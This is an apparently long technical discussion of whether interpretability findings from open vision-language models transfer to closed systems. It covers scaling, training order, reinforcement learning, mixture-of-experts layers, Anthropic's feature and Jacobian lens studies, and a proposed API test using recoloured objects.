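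The text–image study did not test whether learning to generate speech changes how a model reasons. A comparable experiment would compute a direction between text vectors and vectors for generated speech, then remove it while the model answers written questions. Questions about whether two words rhyme could replace the navigation problems, with logic problems again as the control. Moshi, which produces text and audio tokens in one model, would be a better model to test than Qwen3-Omni's Thinker, because training on speech is more likely to change the weights that process text.

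A group with a small budget could also train matched models. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) presents an open speaking model with about 0.1 billion parameters, a separate four-layer Talker and public training data. Researchers could train one version in which speech errors adjust the Thinker and another in which they don't, then repeat the ablation on both. Such a small model can do little reasoning, so they would have to choose questions that both versions answer well. If removing the speech direction made the model worse at rhyming only in the version whose Thinker learned from speech errors, that would be direct evidence that learning to speak had changed how the model processes text.

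## Whether scale, training order and post-training change the mechanism

A proxy can match its target on inputs, outputs and fusion design and still differ in size and training history. The target is probably much larger than the small open models used in most interpretability studies. Its developer may have introduced images at a different point in training, and will have post-trained it extensively. A researcher who applies a finding from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-6 Astra usually assumes that these differences don't affect the finding.

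### Equal loss at different scales

Shukor and colleagues took the broadest measurements of scale. For both fusion designs, they fitted the lowest loss L that their models reached with a given amount of training computation C:

L ∝ C^(−0.0492) without an encoder, and L ∝ C^(−0.0494) with one

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11% in either design. If the fits hold for larger models, neither design becomes more efficient than the other with scale, so a researcher can't use efficiency to rule out either one for a frontier system. But the 457 models have at most 4 billion active parameters, and Shukor and colleagues leave open how far the fits extend.

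Nearly equal exponents are only weak evidence of similar mechanisms. Models with the same average loss can still differ on particular tasks. After fine-tuning, 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without an encoder scored 69.4 and 69.3 on VQAv2, but 25.8 and 28.1 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures. For a given amount of computation, the best models with an encoder also have more parameters and are trained on less data than the best models without one. As with distillation, matching losses don't show whether two models send image information by the same route.

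The study also made models wider without adding layers, so it can't show how a mechanism moves as a network gets deeper. Even within one family, a larger model can have fewer layers. Qwen2.5-VL has 36 layers at 3 billion parameters and 28 at 7 billion.

### One mechanism at four sizes

To find out whether a mechanism survives scaling, researchers have to follow it through several models. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this for attention heads that track the part of a picture the model is describing. They joined six comic panels into a strip and asked Qwen3-VL what was happening in each panel in turn. They scored every head by

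gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

where Aₖₖ is the attention that the last prompt position pays to panel k when the question is about panel k. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

The researchers then forced the top-scoring heads to attend to one chosen panel and asked a general question about the strip. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. Guessing would match the chosen panel 17% of the time, and incoherent answers counted as misses.

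| Qwen3-VL size | Gaze heads redirected | Answer described the chosen panel | Result with other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 billion | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| 8 billion | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| 32 billion | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |

This is good causal evidence that a visual mechanism can persist over a sixteenfold increase in size, although its details changed. The number of heads that gave the best result rose fiftyfold, so "about 100 heads control this" would be wrong for the largest model. The scores also rise and then fall, so there is no trend to extrapolate to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

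Results varied more between model families than between model sizes. Redirecting gaze heads worked 63 to 69% of the time in Qwen2-VL, Ovis1.5 and InternVL3.5, but only 39% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 35% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 8% in Bunny-3B. The three weaker models all had frozen image encoders, so Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form when developers train the encoder together with the language model. Bunny and Ovis1.5 use the same encoder, which only Ovis's developers tuned, but the two models also differ in size, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, Muse Glimmer, whose encoder NVIDIA lists as frozen, might lack gaze heads even if its teacher has them.

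Results for other mechanisms are mixed. Chameleon has its narrow gate at both 7 and 34 billion parameters, but removing the text–image direction from Qwen3-VL damaged answers about colour and material far more at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Researchers therefore have to check each mechanism separately to see whether it persists as models get larger.

### When images enter training

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests training order most directly. The researchers trained small models with 1.5-billion-parameter backbones on 1 trillion tokens each. The first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens were text alone, and the rest were an even mix of text and images. The later the researchers introduced images, the worse the models did on most visual tasks. The benefit to language from delaying images levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

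This comparison can't isolate the effect of order, because the delay also cut the visual data from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion. The researchers fixed this in a larger test, using mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. One model received images from the start, and the other received the same quantity in the last 40% of training. The early model scored higher on both visual understanding (an average of 41.4 against 40.7) and language (52.9% against 51.8%). These gaps are small and come from a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the difference.

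To look for internal changes, the researchers took models that had seen between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half images. Every model had separate MLPs for image positions, which started from random weights. After a longer text-only phase, these image MLPs produced smaller outputs, text positions attended less to image positions, and the tokens that mark an image's beginning and end had smaller embeddings. The researchers call this pattern "vision laziness" and conclude that models that start image training later rely more on knowledge learned from language.

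The measurements are correlational, though, and each has other possible explanations. A small MLP output can still determine an answer. Attention is also an unreliable guide, as we saw with Chameleon's last image token. The marker embeddings might shrink because text-only training never uses them, if the training method pulls unused weights towards zero. A better test would block the image positions in all five models and compare how much their accuracy falls.

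If vision laziness does reduce a model's dependence on images, a proxy that began as a text model would understate how much a jointly trained target relies on them. It is uncertain whether this applies to Qwen3-VL, whose multimodal training was about ten times as long as that in the laziness experiment. Longer multimodal training can erase some effects of starting from a text model. Shukor and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a text model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, again measuring only loss. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, but it may need up to 1 trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images.

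There is less evidence on the choice of data, which developers mostly keep secret. Shukor and colleagues tried four mixtures of captions, text, and documents containing both images and text, and the loss exponent varied only from −0.0463 to −0.0492. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding text while keeping the amount of visual data fixed improved every category of visual understanding. A target's visual abilities may therefore depend partly on text that outsiders can't inspect. Neither study tested whether a particular mechanism appears under one mixture but not another.

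### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and act, which could change how the models use images. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four tasks: crossing a grid without falling into holes (FrozenLake), doing arithmetic with cards (EzPoints), pushing boxes (Sokoban) and finding objects in a simulated house. After 150 training steps, success on FrozenLake rose from 16% to 78%. Performance on questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contains, also improved by up to about 11 percentage points.

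To locate the improvement, the researchers trained probes to read the answers to these questions from three places in the network.

| Probe location | FrozenLake: number of holes | Sokoban: number of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder output | 66–69% throughout | 21–24% throughout |
| Middle layer of the language model | 81%, rising to 92% | 48%, rising to 64% |
| Last layer of the language model | 81%, rising to 86% | 46%, rising to 61% |

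A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, showed the same pattern on FrozenLake. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also shifted a little attention to images during training. Attention per image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average per token.

The researchers then tested whether such a shift could improve answers without any training. In the second half of the original model's layers, they changed attention to

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + λM)V

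where QKᵀ/√d contains the usual attention scores, V the vectors that attention mixes, M is 1 for image positions and 0 for text, and λ sets the extra weight. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on FrozenLake questions, from 82.2% to 83.3% on EzPoints, from 25.0% to 27.9% on Sokoban and from 78.8% to 80.5% on household objects. Extra weight on text positions gave no improvement and usually did harm.

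These gains are consistent with the attention explanation, but the test sets were small. The FrozenLake gain was 9 more correct answers out of 180, and the EzPoints gain was 2. The paper's title also claims more than the probes can show. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder's vectors can change while probe accuracy stays the same.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides stronger evidence about where the important changes occur. It studies three model families with public checkpoints from before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens increased mainly in the middle and late layers. Transplanting layers from those regions into the supervised model improved its reasoning. Freezing the middle or late layers during reinforcement learning removed most of the gains,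 while freezing the early layers had a much weaker effect.

Swapping image vectors between pairs of pictures showed that simple recognition depended mostly on early layers. So a finding about how a model recognises a dog should hold up better after reinforcement learning than one about how it uses a picture during a long chain of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning may barely change image attention in models that also generate images. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared attention maps for ten replayed examples before and after this training. The median correlation was 0.98 for the image vectors used in generation and above 0.99 for those used in understanding. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because the correlation can stay high when attention to every part of an image rises by the same proportion.

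The encoder is not always so stable. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that training on preferred and rejected answers gave encoders stronger and more localised features than supervised fine-tuning did. The paper compares two kinds of post-training, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared a model with an earlier version of itself, so both results could be right. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that post-training leaves the encoder unchanged.

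### Base or post-trained checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues use "base" for the model before their own reinforcement learning, which may already have had other post-training. For choosing a proxy, it is more useful to distinguish a model that has only been pretrained from one that its developer has finished training.

Customers use closed models that have already been post-trained, so a post-trained proxy is the natural choice for studying how those models behave in use. This matters most for behaviour that post-training creates. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-6 Astra to reason before it answers, so a proxy without similar training is poorly suited to studying how a model returns to a chart between reasoning steps.

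A pretrained checkpoint is better for studying where a mechanism comes from, such as whether joint training produces a narrow gate, because later training may have added or removed the mechanism. Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that the choice of checkpoint matters less for early image recognition, so a researcher could reasonably pick whichever has better tools.

Running the same experiment on both the pretrained and post-trained checkpoints is more informative than choosing one. If a mechanism appears in both, it has persisted through one developer's post-training, which makes it more likely to have persisted through the target's. If it appears only in the post-trained checkpoint, it depends on training that the target's developer may have done differently. Gemma 4 offers both kinds of checkpoint, and the three families that Li and colleagues used are also suitable. Both checkpoints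 should receive the same unfinished sentence, such as "This animal is a", because a pretrained model may not follow a chat instruction, and a difference in prompts could look like a difference in mechanism.

### Comparing experts with dense layers

Google describes Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture-of-experts model, but most interpretability studies use dense ones. In a dense layer, one MLP processes every position. A mixture-of-experts layer instead adds

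Σₑ gₑ(h) Eₑ(h)

where the sum runs over the few experts that the router selects for the vector h, Eₑ(h) is an expert's output and gₑ(h) is its weight. Even size becomes ambiguous. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B stores 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it is larger than the dense 8-billion-parameter version by one count and smaller by the other. The same problem affects comparisons with Muse Spark Open.

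Images and text share some representations in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, as earlier work had found in dense models. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave the model a picture of a digit followed by a sum such as "+ 2 =". At the image positions, they subtracted the text vector for that digit and added the text vector for another. In layers 8 to 42 of 48, more than 90% of these edits changed the answer to the one for the new digit.

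The router's choices also show which experts process images and which process text, but an expert that processes mostly images may contribute little to accuracy on visual tests. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lit Up but Not Needed* by removing experts from three models. In Qwen3-VL, 727 of the 6,144 experts served image tokens almost exclusively and received a quarter of all image routing. Removing them reduced average accuracy by less than a point, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by 2.4 points. The table shows changes in average accuracy on five visual tests.

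| Model | Image-only experts removed | All experts silenced at image positions | All experts silenced at text positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −0.8 points | −3.0 points | −45 points |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | +1.8 points | −2.0 points | −37 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −1.0 points | −25.5 points | −37 points |

Much of the specialisation seems to come from load balancing, which encourages the model during training to spread work evenly across experts. When Ge and colleagues switched off the balancing term in Kimi-VL's router, the number of image-only experts fell from 144 to 53, and accuracy changed little. Shukor and colleagues also found experts that specialised in images or text, mostly in the first and last layers. They trained with load balancing too, so the specialisation they found may not show which experts the models needed.

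A single mixture-of-experts proxy may not represent other such models, since Gemma differs from Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, answers depend little on what the experts do at image positions, except when the model has to read text in a picture. In Gemma, the experts at these positions matter for much more than reading text. Ge and colleagues could not explain the difference. Silencing the MLPs at image positions in a dense model such as Qwen3-VL-8B would help show whether the weak dependence comes from having experts at all.

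Work on text models suggests that experts make some parts of a network easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense MLPs, especially when the router selects a small share of the experts. But *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that no single concept explains why the router sends a token to a given expert, though several sparse-autoencoder features together can. A researcher comparing a dense proxy with a mixture-of-experts target should therefore examine what happens at the image and text positions rather than look for one expert that matches a known circuit.

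### Which gaps researchers have measured

| Gap between proxy and target | Measured in open models | Still an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Gaze heads at 2 to 32 billion parameters | That they persist in much larger models |
| Training order | Scores, activity and attention after different text-only phases | That late images change the routes on which answers depend |
| Training data | Loss and scores under different mixtures | That the same mechanisms form under an undisclosed mixture |
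| Reinforcement learning | Probes, attention, and transplanted or frozen layers | That commercial post-training has similarly limited effects on early image processing |
| Experts | Removal of experts in three models | That findings about dense MLPs apply to a closed mixture-of-experts model |

The evidence doesn't show that any of these gaps is harmless in general, or that we can learn nothing about a large model from a small one. Reinforcement learning is the best-understood gap for simple recognition, because Li and colleagues intervened directly on the layers. We know least about how training data affects mechanisms.

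Size is the easiest gap to narrow further. Muse Spark Open has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest model in the gaze-head study. Testing it for the mechanism requires only running the model normally and changing its attention scores, so a group that can already run it could do the test without first training a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder.

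## Testing a proxy's findings on a closed system

A proxy could match its target in size, training and fusion design and still work differently. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can produce the same output through different internal algorithms. Some open models with similar specifications also differ sharply, as Ge and colleagues found with mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. A sceptic can conclude that no resemblance is enough to show that a proxy's finding holds for the target, and that the finding is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it there.

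Taken strictly, this rule would also stop researchers from generalising from one version of Qwen to the next. Using a proxy requires only that a finding will probably carry over, and resemblance between the models can make that more likely. The sceptic has a better case when a mistake would have serious consequences, for example if a company cited a clean result on an open model as evidence that its closed model has no mechanism for deceiving users. The developer of a closed system can test a finding by examining the system's internals, while everyone else has to work from its answers.

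### What Anthropic has found inside Claude

Anthropic published an early result of this kind in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were using at the time. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on vectors from the residual stream halfway through the network. One feature in the largest autoencoder responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also responded to pictures of it, even though the autoencoders were trained on text alone.

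The autoencoder was trained without any vectors from images, so it could not have learned to link text and images. This is good evidence that the middle of a commercial network represents at least some concepts in a form shared by text and images. Claude 3 Sonnet had also been through post-training, so these shared representations either survived post-training or arose from it.

There is much less evidence for images than for text. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 text activations of each feature studied closely, whereas the evidence for images consists of examples. The researchers also tested what features do by setting them to high values. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. These experiments used written prompts, so they don't show that Claude relies on the shared feature when it describes a photograph.

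A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the bridge feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that features become less specific as their activation weakens. A weak response to a picture would therefore mean little without a count of how often the feature responds to unrelated pictures. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the extension to images as very preliminary and estimates that the autoencoders may have missed most of the model's features, so its results don't show what share of Claude's features respond to both text and images.

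The Claude result is compatible with different findings from open models. *Line of Sight* (2025), which trained sparse autoencoders on text and images in LLaVA-NeXT, found that the two kinds of representation were largely separate but became more shared in deeper layers. Claude could have the same arrangement, with a few shared features among many separate ones. It could also have a narrow gate like Chameleon's, if the shared features mattered only at the end-of-image marker. The result makes it more likely that shared concepts extend to closed models, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between Chameleon and LLaVA as a proxy.

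A later note by Tarng, Goel and Kauvar in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines how Claude models represent pictures made of text. It describes features that respond to the eyes of a face drawn in keyboard characters or SVG (a code format for graphics), and also to prose about eyes. They found such features in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed a "smile" feature in the Sonnet 4.5 base model, it drew a frowning face. This is causal evidence about drawing, but the experiments did not test the image pathway because the model received every picture as text tokens. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

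In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that could be applied to photographs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which translates an internal vector into words that the model is inclined to produce now or later. For layer l, the researchers compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

The derivative measures how much a small change to the vector at position t would change the final vector at the same or a later position t′. They average it over positions in 1,000 prompts. The readout is then

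softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

where W is the model's output matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ changes nothing, which works poorly in early layers because the network represents things differently there.

The most convincing experiments again use text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers included "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

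For images, the paper offers only an example. Its introduction says that the lens showed Claude recognising "an image of a face", which could mean a photograph or a face drawn in keyboard characters. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) quotes the company as saying Claude can be seen silently "identifying images", but the quote gives no success rate. A stronger test would be to show Claude a photograph of a spider, ask how many legs the animal has, and make the same swap.

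The lens requires only a model's weights and some prompts, so outsiders can use it on open models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a LessWrong post, applies it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which wrongly answers "yes" when asked about a lamp that isn't in the picture. The post reports that knowledge of the picture can still be read and edited inside the model. If Anthropic applied the lens to Claude using the same pictures, the proxy's readouts could be compared directly with the target's.

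### The blue banana in open models

Researchers outside the developer need a finding that has consequences for a model's answers. For example, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian et al., 2026) examines why a model that receives a picture of a blue banana sometimes calls it yellow. The model might have failed to encode the blue, or it might have encoded the blue but answered according to its expectation that bananas are yellow. The paper calls the second case arbitration failure.

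The study tested ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. At each layer, it applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt and compared the scores of the object's actual and usual colours to find the crossover, the first layer at which the actual colour took a stable lead.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then checked whether the models encoded the picture less well when they answered with the object's usual colour instead of the one shown. For each picture, they measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the recoloured object, such as a blue banana, and for an ordinary one. The average distance when the model answered with the colour shown was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average when it answered with the usual colour. Linear probes also detected the changed colour early in the network, and their confidence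 differed by less than 0.03 between the two groups in the seven smaller models. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have picked up something correlated with the colour, but the results are still evidence against the simple explanation that the models failed to register the change.

To test causation, they patched vectors from the yellow banana's run into the blue banana's run at a layer near the crossover. The last three columns show how many of 100 answers switched from the actual colour to the usual one.

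| Model | Depth of crossover | Actual colour ahead at last layer | All positions patched | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 36% | 91% | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 84 | 84 | 0 |

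Patching only the last position switched at most 1% of answers, so at these layers the answer still depended on information spread over the image positions.

However, the patching doesn't show that expectations override the picture. The inserted vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" matched both the model's expectation and the colour in that picture. A model with no expectations about bananas would also have switched. The paper finds that the score gap at the last layer predicts success (a correlation of 0.85 across seven models), but this isn't independent evidence either, because the study defines success by which colour scores higher at that layer.

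An attempted repair gave mixed support. Nudging InternVL2-8B's vectors towards the actual colour raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4% on 293 new pictures, a net gain of 11 answers. The nudge worked best at layer 3 and gained at most 0.3 points at the crossover. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that an intervention has to come before the competition between the colours develops, but the result would also fit a fault that starts early.

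One account places the fault there. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that training pulls image vectors too close to text and fills them with statistical patterns from language. They found the main directions in which caption vectors vary, k₁, k₂ and so on, and removed them from each image vector v:

v ← v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

where m is the average text vector. Probes could then identify objects better at every layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%. Saini and colleagues studied missing objects rather than unusual colours, so both accounts could be right about their own tasks. But they differ on whether a model still has good visual information when it gives a wrong answer, and a customer can test that.

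### A test through the API

The following test is a constructed example. A researcher makes new pictures of familiar objects in unusual colours, because the developer may have trained on the public ones. Each picture also contains two small squares, A and B. One has the object's actual colour and the other has its usual colour, in random order. The researcher sends every picture twice, in separate conversations, with one of these questions after it:

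- Naming: "What colour is the banana?"
- Matching: "Which square is the same colour as the banana, A or B?"

Putting the image before the question matters because a model whose image positions can't attend to later text then computes the same image vectors in both conversations. A cross-attention model whose encoder never receives the question also computes the same vectors in both. If the model names the colour incorrectly but matches it correctly, the image vectors must have contained enough information about the colour, and the error arose when the model used that information.

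The researcher then sorts the pictures by whether the model named the actual colour or the usual one, and computes

D = A_right − A_wrong

where A_right and A_wrong are the accuracies on the matching question in the two groups. If the colour is encoded equally well in both, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found in open models, D should be close to zero. If the colour was lost before the model reached the question, A_wrong should be much lower. The table gives invented results to show how to interpret the outcomes.

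| A_right | A_wrong | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | The colour was still available after most naming errors, which supports transfer |
| 95% | 50% | The model was guessing after naming errors, which counts against transfer |
| 95% | 10% | The model chose the usual colour both times, so the accounts remain tied |
| 55% | 50% | The model can't do the matching task, so the test is uninformative |

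In the third case, the model's expectation that bananas are yellow might have overridden the image both times, or the image vectors might have represented the banana as yellow. To distinguish these, the researcher could add a sentence after the picture to warn that objects may have unusual colours. If the warning corrects the answers, the image vectors contained the banana's actual colour. If several versions of the warning fail while the model matches colours well on mugs and balloons, which have no usual colour, that is also evidence against the proxy's finding transferring to the closed system.

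There might be too few errors to analyse. In the study's comparison of encodings, Qwen2-VL-72B made the error of favouring the usual colour on only 39 of 493 pictures. A matching accuracy of 85% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way with 39 errors, and about 3.5 points with 400. If a closed model makes almost no errors even on thousands of pictures, the researcher would need harder pictures to test why it would fail.

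The relevant figure for comparison is the open model's answer accuracy, because a customer of the closed system can observe only answers and perhaps a few log-probabilities. InternVL2-8B's accuracy in the repair experiment was 83.6% before any repair, although the actual colour was ahead at the last layer for 58% of pictures. Wording also adds noise. In three of the open models, only about 82% of pictures produced the same winning colour across all eight versions of the naming question. Using several wordings of both questions would help separate a real difference from this noise.

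It would be sensible to leave out the study's other task, which asked which of two objects is bigger. When the researchers asked which was smaller instead, the models' choices were consistent with their earlier ones only 48 to 54% of the time, close to chance. This suggests the models responded partly to keywords.

The study read the open models' scores from a single step, but GPT-6 Astra reasons before it answers and can call a code interpreter, which it might use to measure the banana's colour directly. A researcher should switch off tools and use as little reasoning as the API allows. If the model still reasons at length, a correct matching answer might come from a different procedure than the one in the study.

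The researcher should also run the whole test on open models first. They could use probes to confirm that Qwen2-VL-7B encodes the colours, then make a second version with the colour directions removed from the image vectors. The test should give a small D for the original model and a large D for the modified one. If it can't distinguish these two, it can't identify the mechanism in a closed model.

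### Why matching answers are weak evidence

Suppose that a closed model also calls some blue bananas yellow, and that it does so less often than a 7-billion-parameter model. Both facts fit arbitration failure, but they also fit poor encoding, since a better model should make fewer mistakes on either account. How much a result favours mechanism M over a rival R depends on how much more likely M makes it:

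odds after the test = odds before × P(result given M) / P(result given R)

Suppose M and R start at even odds, and take these invented probabilities as an illustration. If M would produce the result 90% of the time and R would produce it 60% of the time, observing the result moves the odds to 1.5 to 1 in M's favour and raises M's probability from 50% to only 60%. If R would produce it just 15% of the time, the odds become 6 to 1 and M's probability rises to about 86%. A good behavioural test therefore has a result that would be surprising if the rival were true, which is why D is more useful than the overall error rate.

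Even the 86% figure holds only if M and R are the only possibilities. A third mechanism might produce the same result. For example, a closed model might answer naming questions partly from a memorised description of bananas and matching questions by comparing patches directly, with no competition between two colour words at any layer. D would still be near zero. The test can support the claim that the colour remains available after an error, but not the claim that the crossover happens 57% of the way through the network.

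Single-token routes are even harder to test. Serra and colleagues found the narrow gate by blocking the text from attending to one marker. A customer of a closed model can't do this, and can't delete any such marker either, because the provider's software inserts it. An indirect test would be to send a crowded picture whole, then cut into four separate pictures. A model with a gate might do better with the four because it would have four markers to carry the information. But the provider may also enlarge each piece or give it more image positions, which would help a model without a gate too. An improvement therefore wouldn't show that the model has a gate.

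A researcher who plans to test a proxy's finding on a closed system should state it, while studying the proxy, as a claim about what information survives, whether a later instruction can recover it, or which errors should occur together. An ordinary API is better suited to testing these claims than to testing claims about particular attention heads, directions or experts.

### Access to internal states

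Some claims need an experiment on the target model's internals, and one way to run it is to work with the developer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a study of sparse autoencoders from the Anthropic Fellows Program, by Der, Kamath and Thompson. Such a programme could let researchers check whether a mechanism found in a proxy also exists in Claude, if it gives them access to Claude's internal vectors. Joint publication alone doesn't show that they have this access, because a fellow could do such work on an open model.

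Outsiders may be able to test a closed model without its weights by sending the developer a fixed experiment to run and getting back a few summary numbers. For the narrow gate, two caption scores would be enough to start, one from the intact model and one with the marker blocked. For the blue banana, the developer could return probe accuracy for right and wrong answers, or report how often "blue" appears in the Jacobian lens when the model answers "yellow". Anthropic could already run the Jacobian lens test, since the method is its own.

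Trade secrets make such an arrangement harder but not impossible. Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet without disclosing the model's size, and left the units off some plots. Withholding such details protects the developer but leaves outsiders unable to check how it ran the experiment. Outsiders could ask the developer to also run the same code on an open model, then compare that result with their own. They would also need to know exactly which version of the closed model the developer had tested.
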